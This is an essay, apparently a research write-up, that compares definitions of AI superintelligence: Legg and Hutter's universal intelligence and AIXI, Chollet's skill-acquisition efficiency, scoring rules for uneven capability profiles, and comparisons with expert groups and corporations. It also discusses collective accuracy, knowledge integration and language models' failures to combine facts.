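The perfect chess program scores 1/4,096, or about 0.0002. The simple learner scores 0.9/4 + 0.8/16 = 0.275, over a thousand times as much. Raising the learner's reward in the first environment from 0.9 to 1 would add 0.025 to its score, about a hundred times what mastering chess would add.

Legg and Hutter similarly rank the real Deep Blue below a very basic program that keeps statistics on which actions have worked well. They write that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it.

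That seems right for chess computers, but the weighting is awkward for defining superintelligence. Describing legal practice or drug design would take an enormous program, so each has almost no weight. Complex environments count for more as a group than the toy example suggests, because each extra bit doubles the number of possible programs, but most of these environments have nothing to do with anything people care about. If a system went from mediocre to superhuman in every profession, its improvement in those professions would add almost nothing to its score.

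The weights also depend on the reference machine. Suppose a different machine reads the first bit of a program as a switch, where 1 means "chess" and 0 means "run the rest as before". Chess now has a complexity of 1, and the other two environments have complexities of 3 and 5. The chess program scores 0.5 and the simple learner 0.1375, so their ranking reverses although neither has changed. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the choice of machine can alter rankings. They expected it to matter little for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine is simple, but they knew of no elegant way to single one out.

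*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses Legg and Hutter's attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor. One of their own examples depends on it. A man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each in turn. Saying yes earns the note in each of the first twelve rounds, so a sensible person says yes again in the 13th, unaware that the man will shoot them for it. Legg and Hutter still count yes as the intelligent answer, because it was the best choice given the evidence. Their measure gives simpler environments more weight, so betting on simple patterns works on average by construction. In the real world it works only if the world tends to follow simple patterns, which often seems true but is an empirical claim.

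AIXI, an agent Hutter had designed earlier, has the highest possible score. At each step, AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far and gives simpler ones more weight. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter's introduction to the theory, claims to give strong arguments that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible.

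AIXI begins with no information about our world. At first it could not name a single country and would fail any test of human knowledge, yet no agent can score higher on Legg and Hutter's measure. It is hard to think of a capability definition further from one based on aggregated human knowledge.

Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment. Some incomputable quantities are still "limit computable", which means a program could keep revising its answer and eventually settle on the right one, even if nobody could tell when it had. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves that AIXI isn't even limit computable, although a version that comes within a chosen small margin of the best expected reward is.

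Genewein and colleagues call this theoretical ideal Universal AI and treat it as the endpoint of a continuum that includes AGI and ASI, but nobody knows where people fall on that scale. Legg and Hutter thought that humans might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialized for processing sensory input. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that the measure is only asymptotically computable, so a practical test has to estimate it. Legg and Hutter had suggested generating random programs and testing an agent in the environments those programs describe. Without at least a rough human score, nobody can say which scores would count as "far exceeds humans".

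### Chollet's case against measuring skill

François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, rejects absolute scales of intelligence like Legg and Hutter's. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that human minds, like human bodies, are suited to only some challenges. A human body can climb Everest and play basketball but would not last on the surface of Venus. Similarly, people are very good at finding the shortest route through a handful of points but surprisingly bad at finding the longest. Chollet concludes that tests of general intelligence should use tasks that matter to humans, and accepts that the value of each task is subjective.

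His bigger disagreement is with the idea that performance shows intelligence. Chollet regards skill as only the output of intelligence, and thinks developers can "buy" as much of it as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His full formula averages over many tasks and courses of training, but for a single task it comes down roughly to:

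$$\text{efficiency} \approx \frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

Generalization difficulty, $GD$, is how much the test differs from what the system practised. Chollet calculates it from the shortest program that does perfectly in training, $P_{\text{train}}$, and the shortest one that does well enough in the test, $P_{\text{test}}$:

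$$GD = \frac{H(P_{\text{test}} \mid P_{\text{train}})}{H(P_{\text{test}})}$$

Here $H(P_{\text{test}})$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $P_{\text{test}}$, and the numerator is the length of the extra program needed to produce $P_{\text{test}}$ from $P_{\text{train}}$. The difficulty is 0 if the training solution works in the test, because no extra program is needed, and 1 if the training solution doesn't help at all.

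Suppose two systems reach the same skill at an unfamiliar game whose generalization difficulty is 0.5. One needed 10 units of prior knowledge and practice, and the other needed 10,000. The first is a thousand times as intelligent for this game by Chollet's measure, even though both play equally well.

A system that only stores more information scores poorly for two reasons. Everything it stores adds to the denominator, as prior knowledge or as experience. And if a test covers something it has stored, the generalization difficulty is close to zero, so even a perfect answer adds almost nothing to the score. A system that held everything humans know could therefore score lower than a child who works out a new puzzle in a minute. In mid-2025, Yudkowsky and Soares similarly guessed that GPT-5 was less general at reasoning than a child, even though it could recite from more textbooks.

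However, Chollet's definition could also exclude a system that most people would call superintelligent. A system that cures most cancers and proves theorems nobody else can might still learn less efficiently than a medical student if it needed a million lifetimes of training data. Anyone worried about what it could do with its skills would care very little about how it got them. Conversely, the definition would include a brilliant learner that had not yet learned to do anything useful.

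Chollet would probably reply that the world keeps changing, and that a system whose skills all come from data will fail when something new happens. This reply is good where data is scarce, but weaker where a system can practise in simulation, because a million simulated lifetimes might take a week. Chollet claims that his definition is useful for guiding research, not that it is the only true one.

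Chollet's approach compares a system's learning efficiency with that of an ordinary person facing a new puzzle, so piling up training data doesn't easily satisfy it. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more practical worry that a test made from one class of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles rather than general intelligence.

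A fair comparison would also require both sides to start with similar knowledge. Chollet wants tests to rely only on what he thinks people are born with, such as basic ideas about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and geometry. Under his rules, a system with more built-in knowledge should not take the test. A language model trained on much of the internet starts with far more knowledge, whether that counts as prior knowledge or as experience.

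### How many failures to allow

Definitions based on performance must account for systems with jagged profiles, which are far above human level at some tasks and below it at others. Bostrom's "virtually all domains" allows some exceptions, but it could mean 90 percent or 99 percent of domains.

A system could be superhuman on 95 tasks out of 100 and worse than an ordinary person on the other five. If the best human scores 100 on every task, the system might score 150 on each of the 95 and 40 on each of the five.

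| Scoring rule | Result | Superhuman? |
|---|---|---|
| Average | (95 × 150 + 5 × 40) / 100 = 144.5 | Yes, easily |
| Minimum | 40 | No |
| Share of tasks passed | 95% | Yes if the bar is "most" or 90%, no if it is 99% |

The average almost completely hides the failures, since it would still be 142.5 if the system scored zero on all five tasks. The minimum has a different fault: it would stay at 40 however much the system improved at the other 95. Still, some researchers prefer strict rules. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) uses a system's worst result within each family of tasks, and assigns a level only if the system passes the threshold in every family.

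*A Definition of AGI* (2025) describes AGI as matching a well-educated adult and averages scores for ten abilities, each worth 10 percent. GPT-5 scored 58 percent. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) recalculated this score with the geometric mean, the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, and got 16 percent. The harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more, gave about zero.

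The main reason was a single score of zero, for storing long-term memories. A zero would normally make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaced it with a tiny positive number. A number a thousand times larger, though still tiny, would have roughly doubled the 16 percent result. Fourati rejects using the minimum score as too insensitive and recommends averaging the results over a range of rules from lenient to strict, which gives GPT-5 24 percent.

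These intermediate rules barely lower the score of the system that fails five tasks out of 100. Its geometric mean is about 140 and its harmonic mean about 132, both still well above the best humans. If it scored 1 instead of 40 on the five tasks, its harmonic mean would drop to about 18. The rules mostly penalize near-total failure, and a system that is merely bad at a few tasks loses little.

The examiner can also change the score by dividing the tasks differently. Suppose a system passes 95 out of 100 tasks. If the examiner splits each of the five failed tasks into four, and the system fails all of them, it passes 95 out of 115, or 83 percent. If the examiner merges the five into one, it passes 95 out of 96, or 99 percent. Neither list is obviously unfair, because nobody knows how many tasks "conversation" or "mathematics" contains. Giving each ability equal weight doesn't solve this problem.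 *A Definition of AGI* gives auditory processing as much weight as mathematics, which may be reasonable for describing a mind but would be a strange choice for predicting scientific discoveries.

Burnell and colleagues prefer to report a profile of ten mental faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. They compare each system with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. A profile shows weaknesses that an average would hide, but anyone who wants to call a system superintelligent still has to choose a cutoff. They discuss one possible cutoff, the 99th percentile in all ten faculties. Very few people, if any, would reach it in all ten, but in each faculty about one person in a hundred would match or beat a system that only just reached it.

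Morris and colleagues expect the required share of tasks to be very high but probably below 100 percent, because individual people are also inconsistent and we still call them generally intelligent. That is a fair argument for allowing some failures in AGI, which is supposed to resemble a person. It is less convincing for superintelligence, since the word is meant for AI that people can no longer keep up with.

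Which five tasks a system fails at probably matters more than the number of failures. A system that couldn't tell a good joke from a bad one could still run a laboratory, but one that couldn't plan would struggle with long projects of every kind, even if it could do each individual task superbly. Burnell and colleagues expect weaknesses in the faculties they list to have effects like this, though they say that researchers still need to demonstrate the link. Yudkowsky and Soares's phrase "practically important" excludes failures like the one with jokes, but somebody still has to decide which tasks are important.

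A system might also get around a weakness by writing a program for the task it does badly, or by paying a person to do it. Burnell and colleagues favour testing a system together with its built-in tools, as long as the people in the comparison get the same tools. By that standard, a program the system writes for itself should probably count as its own ability. Hiring a person is different because the system still depends on human skill, and the person can refuse.

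## Definitions that compare AI with groups of people

An AI system that outperforms every individual could still do worse than people working together, so some definitions compare its abilities with those of a large team. These definitions avoid adding up individuals' intelligence, but someone still has to decide how the team works together.

### DeepMind's hypothetical research field

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind give the most detailed definition of this kind. They define an ASI as a system that exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. At a minimum, it must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and textbooks of 2010. It must also finish sooner, perhaps by a factor of ten or more.

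A group of 30,000 experts would do 300,000 person-years of work over the decade, and the system would have about one year to do better. Genewein and colleagues compare the group to an entire specialized research field or a large corporation. They allow the system to consist of millions of copies running in parallel, and they set a high standard partly so that they don't have to specify when many copies count as one system.

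The group doesn't have to use all its members. In a footnote, Genewein and colleagues explain that they mean the best result that people recruited from the whole human population could achieve, whether it comes from one brilliant person or from a group of the ideal size. The human score on a task $t$ is then

$$H(t) = \max_{S} \; q(S, t)$$

where $S$ is any group of people up to the maximum size and $q(S,t)$ is the quality of its work. For writing a sonnet the ideal size is probably one, and for developing a vaccine it may be thousands. Allowing more people can never lower this score, because the best group can simply leave the others out.

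Real research fields are far less organized. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* argued that scientists cannot absorb, or even know about, most of what other scientists produce. Using four lists of important advances, the commenter estimated that the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One, who had worked on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, recalled that the first experiments were fairly simple but each later one was much harder.

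Both explanations predict fewer advances per scientist, so the estimate doesn't show which is right. But if poor coordination accounts for even part of the decline, DeepMind's hypothetical group would outperform any real field of the same size, and a system could surpass real scientists well before it counted as an ASI.

Genewein and colleagues fix the technology at 2010 levels because better tools and education make people more capable, so a standard based on human performance would otherwise keep rising. In the extreme case, people could match an ASI at any task by building one and asking it to do the task, so no system could exceed them. Genewein and colleagues think the hypothetical group could not do this in ten years with 2010 technology.

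A standard tied to a fixed date becomes less useful as people improve. In 2010, working out the three-dimensional shape of a protein often took a laboratory months or years, whereas AlphaFold can now predict many shapes in minutes. A system that only ran AlphaFold would beat the 2010 experts at this task, but so would a biology student using it today. By 2040, beating the experts of 2010 might be very weak evidence that a system could outmatch people using the tools of 2040.

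In his 2014 book, Bostrom also tied his threshold for superintelligent groups to a particular period, the early twenty-first century. He remarked that humanity today might come close to superintelligence by the standards of the last ice age.

The factor of ten in the speed condition should probably apply only to the parts of a task that intelligence can speed up. To find out whether a new hip implant lasts ten years in patients, for example, even a very intelligent system has to wait ten years, unless it can simulate the human body well enough to replace the trial.

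Genewein and colleagues also considered a definition that doesn't depend on a date. A system would be an ASI if it performed virtually the same alone as it did with a large group of people. They call this "human obsolescence", because people would add almost nothing to the system's performance.

Chess programs would have met the obsolescence standard years after they could beat every human player. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but in 2005 two amateurs using three ordinary computers won an online tournament that allowed any combination of people and machines. People could still improve a program's play when they could no longer beat it alone. Today they can add little, if anything, to the strongest programs.

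Genewein and colleagues rejected this alternative partly because it sets a higher bar, perhaps a much higher one if people can use AI to extend their own abilities. They also thought it would encourage the mistaken idea that people would no longer be needed. People would still have to direct a system towards results they find useful, even if they could add nothing to its thinking.

The obsolescence standard would also be hard to test. A system that ignored every human suggestion would perform the same with or without people, so it would pass even if it were stupid. If people could overrule the system, their bad decisions could make the combined team worse than the system alone, and an excellent system would fail because the two results differed.

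### Expert ensembles

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* compares the AI with "expert ensembles" that work with the same infrastructure and under the same price limits. Its margin $m(F_i)$, the AI's average lead in a family of tasks $F_i$ measured in standard errors, feeds into a second score called coverage. This is the share of families in which the AI clearly wins:

$$\Gamma = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \chi(F_i), \qquad \chi(F_i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m(F_i) \geq \zeta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

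Here $N$ is the number of families and $\zeta$ is the threshold for a clear win. An AI that clearly wins in 19 families out of 20 has a coverage of 0.95. The scale requires a coverage of at least 0.95 for superintelligence, but it also requires a clear win in every family, so this AI does not qualify. According to the paper itself, the second condition makes the first redundant.

Equal price limits are fair in one way, since a large team of experts is expensive, but they can make the human side very small. A limit of $1,000 per task might buy one expert for a day, whereas DeepMind compares the AI with a research field. The scale also allows the best existing automated systems to replace the experts, in which case the AI only has to beat other programs.

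The scale has an odd requirement about the AI's own teamwork. For each task, it compares the score of a single agent, $C_1$, with the best score of several agents working together, $C_{\text{team}}$. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the benefit of teamwork is

$$s = \frac{C_{\text{team}} - C_1}{1 - C_1}$$

If one agent scores 0.6 and a team scores 0.9, the team has gained 0.3 of the 0.4 still available, so $s$ is 0.75. The scale averages $s$ over tasks, subtracts a penalty for agents that get stuck and rescales the result, which must be at least 0.9 for superintelligence. But if a single agent scores 0.99 on every task and a team does no better, $s$ is zero and the system doesn't count as superintelligent. People need teams because each person can do only so much, but it seems like a mistake to require that a machine also do better in a team.

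The scale doesn't specify how the human experts combine their work. They might vote, divide the task or let the best expert decide, and each method could give a different human score.

### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Chen (2023), in *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, quotes the passages in which Bostrom sets out his three forms of superintelligence. Bostrom's example of a speed superintelligence is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular human brain. At 10,000 times normal speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times normal speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. (Eight hours at that speed comes to about 900 years.)

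A collective superintelligence must, as a whole, vastly outperform "any current cognitive system" across many very general domains. Such groups are best at problems that divide into parts that members can solve separately, with answers they can check independently. They improve when they gain members or become better organized.

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". *Superintelligence 5* explains this by comparing people with other animals. A million chimpanzees would not prove a theorem, no matter how long they had or how well they cooperated.

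Speed and numbers help with different tasks. A thousand people could proofread a long novel quickly by taking a page each, but none of them would understand the ending. That requires one reader to read the pages in order, and a faster reader would finish sooner.

*Superintelligence 5* suggests that a fast mind could do anything a comparable group could do, by doing the members' jobs one after another. It would also save the time members spend communicating. A possible exception is a group whose members have different knowledge and approaches, although a fast mind could try different approaches at different times. Bostrom thought that each form of superintelligence could create the others, so in the long run they could all do the same tasks.

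DeepMind's definition doesn't require superintelligence to take any particular form, but its speed condition could exclude some quality superintelligences. A system that thought at human speed might have ideas that the researchers in any field would never have, yet take as long as people do on ordinary tasks.

### Whether companies already qualify

If a group can be superintelligent, superintelligences may already exist. In *I Think, Therefore AI*, Hillis (2015) describes governments and corporations as "ambitious semi-autonomous constructions" that people have long been building. A contributor to Edge, the website that published Hillis's essay, goes further and calls such organizations intelligences that are "superpowerful in some senses", though weaker than people in others. The contributor also argues that these organizations are developing goals that don't necessarily match those of the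 people who created or own them.

The science-fiction writers Charles Stross and Ted Chiang made related arguments in 2017. Stross described corporations as slow AIs. Chiang compared technology companies that pursue growth whatever the consequences to an imaginary AI that covers the world in strawberry fields because its makers told it to pick strawberries.

Stross and Chiang were mostly writing about companies' goals, and a company could have bad goals without being superintelligent. *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*, a video by the AI safety educator Robert Miles, examines the argument about ability, which is that corporations can reason about the world in general and outperform individuals across a range of cognitive tasks. That is true, but "a range" is much less than the "practically every field" that Bostrom required when he excluded companies in 1998.

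Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* replies that companies are superhuman only at tasks that many people can share. Boeing can design a much better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But if a company the size of Microsoft had tried to play Go in 2010, it would probably not have played much better than the strongest player on its staff, and it would have lost to the world champion.

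Arbital argues that business strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, and that companies usually have worse strategic judgement than their smartest employee. Some companies run internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on future events, and these markets can combine what employees know about the near future. But nobody knows a similar way to combine their judgement about strategy.

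One test in Yudkowsky's definition is that no person should be able to find a plan that serves a superintelligence's goals better than its own. Companies fail this test. Arbital notes that people can often see a better strategy than the one a company is following, and that a company's share price often falls right after it does something stupid.

Companies aren't faster than people either. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from Target, the American retail chain. An employee can react as quickly as anyone else, but the company as a whole does no new thinking in that moment. It may have taken months or years to work out the procedures that put the employee there.

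Having more people also doesn't make up for a lack of exceptional ability. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* suggests that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity, where Einstein succeeded. It concludes that corporations are superintelligent only in a limited sense.

These replies are convincing about companies but less so about humanity as a whole, which includes Einstein and the world Go champion. If we score humanity by its best person or group at each task, it at least equals every individual at everything. It still doesn't meet Good's definition, which requires a machine to "far surpass" everyone at every intellectual activity. At mental calculation, for example, humanity is only as fast as its fastest person.

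Humanity cannot be a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's sense either, because it would have to outperform itself. DeepMind's definition also excludes humanity, but less directly. Everyone alive today, using today's technology, could probably beat 30,000 experts with 2010 technology at many problems, but not at virtually all of them and ten times faster, as the definition requires.

### How the rule of combination changes a group's ability

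AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* lists several things that groups can do but their members cannot do alone. Ten therapists can see ten times as many patients as one. A hospital can treat more kinds of illness than any of its doctors. A trivia team may answer more questions than any one member could. However, the ten therapists may not help anyone the best of them couldn't help alone, and the trivia team has to recognize which member is right.

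Suppose a group can always recognize its members' best idea, and the quality of ideas follows a bell curve. If each person contributes one idea, the best of a million will typically be about 4.9 standard deviations above average, just as the highest IQ among a million people is. A machine whose ordinary ideas were five standard deviations above the human average would therefore typically match the best idea from a million people. Its lead would be larger if the group often failed to recognize its best idea.

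Voting can help a group much more than this, under the right conditions. The French mathematician Condorcet published the classic result, now known as his jury theorem, in 1785. Voters choose between two answers, one of which is correct. Each voter is right with probability $p$, and their errors are independent, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If the number of voters $n$ is odd, the probability that the majority is right is

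$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly $k$ voters are right, and the sum covers every case in which they form a majority. If three voters are each right 60 percent of the time, all three are right with probability $0.6^3 = 0.216$, and exactly two are right with probability $3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.432$. The majority is therefore right 64.8 percent of the time. With 101 such voters, it is right about 98 percent of the time.

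A specialist who was right 90 percent of the time would be more accurate than any of the 101 voters but less accurate than their majority. The theorem also implies that majority voting lowers accuracy when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If each were right only 40 percent of the time, the majority would be right only about 2 percent of the time.

The improvement depends on voters making their mistakes independently. Their mistakes would not be independent if, for example, an error in a popular textbook or a tempting but wrong argument fooled most people on four questions in ten.

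| Type of question | Share of questions | Each voter is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60% | 80% | Almost always |
| Misleading | 40% | 30% | Almost never |
| All questions | 100% | 60% | About 60% |

Each voter is still right 60 percent of the time overall, but now the majority is too. Adding a million more voters would not help, because they would get the same misleading questions wrong. The specialist who is right 90 percent of the time now beats the group. This requires a correlation of only 0.25 between any two voters, which experts with the same training could well reach.

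People who think differently should be less likely to make the same mistakes. In a 2004 paper, the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page argued that a diverse group can outperform a group of the best individual problem solvers. They tested this in a simulation with 2,000 positions in a circle, each with a random value up to 100. Each solver searched for a high value using three step sizes between 1 and 12. It moved ahead by one of these steps whenever that led to a higher value, and stopped when none of them did.

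In a group, the solvers took turns, each starting where the last one had stopped, until none of them could improve the result. Hong and Page compared the ten solvers that did best alone with ten chosen at random. The random group finished about two points higher on average. The best solvers tended to have similar step sizes, so they got stuck in the same places.

Hong and Page also proved that, under certain assumptions, a random group from a large enough pool of solvers will beat an equally large group of the pool's best individuals. They assumed, among other things, that no solver always finds the best answer alone, but that for any other answer, at least one type of solver can improve on it.

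The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized the theorem in 2014. She pointed out that a pool can contain many copies of the same solver, so in a large enough pool the "best 100" are 100 copies of the single best solver, and they all get stuck at the same point. A large random group almost certainly contains every type of solver, and Hong and Page assumed that one of them can always improve an answer that isn't yet the best. The conclusion therefore follows almost immediately from the assumptions. Thompson also attributed the simulation's result to randomness rather than diversity.

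Thompson seems right that the theorem has little bearing on real experts, who are not copies of one another. It may be more relevant to an AI company that runs thousands of copies of its best model, unless the copies try different approaches. The simulation is harder to dismiss, and the philosopher Daniel Singer defended the diversity explanation in 2019. But the simulation uses random values, so skill on one circle of numbers poorly predicts performance on another. In the same year, Patrick Grim, Singer and others found that the result depends on this randomness. When nearby positions have similar values, skill carries over from one problem to the next, and the best individuals can form the better group.

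A 1999 chess game shows how much the rule matters when one person is far more skilled than the rest. Kasparov played White against "the World", more than 50,000 people who voted online for each of Black's moves. They had a day to choose each move, a public forum for discussing it, and suggestions from four strong young players. Kasparov won after 62 moves and about four months. He said he had never put so much effort into a single game, so the World must have played far better than most of its members could have alone.

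Chess is a bad fit for Condorcet's theorem. There are usually dozens of legal moves rather than two, amateurs often miss the best one, and many of them make the same tempting mistakes. Voting on one move at a time also makes it hard to follow a plan, because the move that wins today's vote may belong to a different plan from yesterday's. The World partly solved this problem by following one of its advisers, Irina Krush, whose detailed analysis many voters trusted. When her recommendation for move 58 did not appear in time, the voters chose a move that lost quickly.

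The World team lost to Kasparov when its members voted on moves, but DeepMind's rule for scoring groups would give a different result. It uses the best that any person or group could achieve, and that includes Kasparov's own play. With Kasparov added, the same 50,000 people would score at least as well as he does if they let him choose the moves, but probably much worse if he had only one vote.

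## Whether combining existing knowledge produces new abilities

A single machine that had learned everything the 50,000 voters knew about chess would not need to vote. People who expect a great deal from a machine with all of humanity's knowledge usually assume that it would also draw conclusions nobody has drawn because no one person knows all the necessary facts. This requires integration, which means combining separate pieces of knowledge to produce conclusions or abilities that none of them gave alone.

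There has been good evidence since the 1980s that the published literature contains valuable conclusions nobody has drawn, but it is much less certain that a machine will draw them just because it has the necessary information.

### Undiscovered public knowledge

In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson gave such conclusions a name, "undiscovered public knowledge". His first example was about Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold or stress makes small blood vessels in the fingers and toes tighten until the skin turns white. There were around 2,000 articles on Raynaud's and 1,000 on fish oil in the diet, and the two groups of researchers had little to do with each other. Swanson happened to notice that they were describing the same things:

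1. Articles on Raynaud's reported that patients' blood was often too viscous, that their platelets (the cell fragments that start a clot) clumped too easily, and that their blood vessels overreacted.
2. Articles on fish oil reported that it made blood less viscous, platelets less likely to clump and vessels less reactive.
3. Fish oil might therefore help people with Raynaud's, which nobody had proposed.

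Some Are Useful's *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?* describes a general pattern in which some articles link A to B, others link B to C, and the link between A and C is worth investigating.

This resembles the distributed knowledge of the nurse and the pharmacist, except that Swanson's conclusion did not follow with certainty. Thick blood might be a side effect of Raynaud's, in which case thinning it would do nothing for the fingers. Combining the two literatures produced a hypothesis that someone still had to test on patients.

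Researchers at Albany Medical College tested fish oil in a controlled trial with 32 Raynaud's patients. Swanson cited their conclusion that fish oil may help patients tolerate cold and delay the spasms as support for his method. But the full results, published in 1989, showed that fish oil helped only patients whose Raynaud's wasn't caused by another disease.

In 1988 Swanson linked magnesium to migraine through eleven separate connections. For example, drugs that block calcium from entering cells can prevent migraine, and magnesium is a natural calcium blocker. Two German trials of magnesium in 1996 had different results. In one, with 81 patients, the frequency of attacks fell by 42 percent with magnesium and 16 percent with a placebo. In the other, with 69 patients, about 29 percent of patients improved with either magnesium or a placebo. In 2012 the American Academy of Neurology rated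 magnesium "probably effective" for preventing migraine.

Two hypotheses that hold up fairly well are impressive for someone with no medical practice, but they don't show how common such conclusions are. Many substances affect the blood and many diseases involve it, so most links of this kind presumably lead nowhere. Swanson published the ones that looked promising to him, and choosing them was a large part of the work.

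### How a model can outplay its teachers

Language models start by imitating what people have written, so it isn't obvious how they could do better than those people. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in chess. They trained small transformers, the kind of neural network behind language models, on records of online games between players rated no higher than a chosen limit. A model trained on players rated up to 1,000 played at about 1,500. A model trained on players rated up to 1,300 also surpassed them, but one trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not, which the researchers attributed to less variety in its data.

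As chess, this was nothing special even in 2024, since AlphaZero had become far stronger years earlier without any human games. The experiment is still useful because it shows where the improvement comes from. The models surpassed their teachers only at a low "temperature", a setting that controls how often a model picks something other than its favourite option. If the model gives move $a$ a probability of $p(a)$, then at temperature $\tau$ it plays that move with probability

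$$p_\tau(a) = \frac{p(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b p(b)^{1/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move as often as the players in its training data did, so it plays like one of them picked at random and cannot be better on average than the best of them. At lower temperatures, it plays the most popular move more often.

Suppose 40 percent of players find the right move in some position. In one case, the rest split evenly among six mistakes, with 10 percent making each. In the other, 45 percent make the same tempting mistake, and the remaining 15 percent split evenly among three others.

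| Temperature | Right move, scattered mistakes | Right move, shared blunder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 43% |
| 0.1 | Over 99.9% | 24% |
| Close to 0 | Almost always | Almost never |

The model's choice of each move is in effect a vote among its teachers, and it has the same weakness as a vote among Condorcet's voters. Voting corrects mistakes that people make independently but reproduces the ones they share.

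*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) calls this effect skill denoising and uses simulated experts to study two other ways a model can surpass its sources. In skill selection, the model learns from specialists who mostly write about their own subjects, and imitates the right one for each question. In skill generalization, it learns to combine what different experts know. This requires training data with varied phrasing and some examples of combined knowledge, so that a general rule is simpler to learn than a long list of separate answers.

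Only skill generalization integrates knowledge. The chemist scored 90 in chemistry and 40 in law, and the lawyer scored 30 and 85. A model that answers chemistry questions like the chemist and law questions like the lawyer averages 87.5, well above either, without using chemistry and law together. It would be no help with a chemical patent that needed both. Denoising doesn't combine knowledge either, because someone in the crowd had already found each good move.

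The taxonomy leaves out a fourth possibility, skill discovery, in which a model learns to do something none of its sources could do. Most people have this possibility in mind when they imagine a superintelligence.

### Facts that models hold but fail to connect

Language models can fail at far simpler connections than Swanson's. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues described the "reversal curse", in which a model that learns a fact in one direction often can't produce it in the other. GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity child only 33 percent of the time. For example, it could identify Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer but often couldn't say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is. When the researchers trained models on invented facts stated in only one direction, accuracy in the other direction was close to zero.

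Language models have similar trouble with questions that require two facts. In 2022 Ofir Press and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on questions such as where the winner of a certain prize was born. When a model could answer both halves separately, it still got the combined question wrong about 40 percent of the time, and this rate did not fall in larger models.

Tests with real facts are hard to interpret because the combined answer may already be in the training data. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) avoided this by training Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. Without writing out the intermediate step, the models did no better than chance at combining two invented facts they had learned from separate documents. They succeeded when both facts appeared together in a training document or in the prompt, or when one was a real fact they already knew.

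Language models sometimes fail to combine facts even when the prompt contains them. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested models on arguments such as "Socrates is human, and all humans are mortal, so Socrates is mortal." When they added irrelevant premises, the models tended to guess among the possible conclusions. A tiny three-layer model they trained on such problems also guessed for a long time, then suddenly reached 100 percent accuracy.

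Later research suggests that models struggle to combine facts because of how they store them, and that training can fix much of the problem. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) taught a model to map each linking item to itself, so that a person who appeared in one fact as a prize winner and in another as born in a certain place became a single entry. The model could then answer two-step questions it had failed before, although it used a shortcut rather than reasoning step by step. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) traces the failure to a mismatch in fine-tuning, the extra training that adds new facts to a finished model. Fine-tuning stores a fact as an answer for the model to give, but the second step needs it stored as something the model can look up. When the new facts were stored in the right form, models combined them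 more often than they combined facts they already knew.

Most of the failures also disappear when a model writes out its reasoning, as the leading models now do routinely. Finding out who won a prize and then where she was born is easy if the question makes both steps obvious. Swanson had no such question, and nothing in an article on Raynaud's would lead a reader to look up fish oil.

These results also complicate defining superintelligence by aggregated knowledge, because what a model knows depends partly on what it can do with that knowledge. An examiner who asked GPT-4 to name Tom Cruise's mother would credit it with a fact that an examiner who asked it to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son might conclude it lacked.

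### Patel's question and Gwern's reply

Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025) quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asking why models that have memorized nearly all human knowledge have not made one new connection that led to a discovery. He thinks even a moderately intelligent person who had memorized that much would notice that two things cause related symptoms and see a cure. The economist Alex Tabarrok, who wrote the post, had joked in 2023 that the models probably had made such connections and nobody had asked them, but by 2025 he was less sure.

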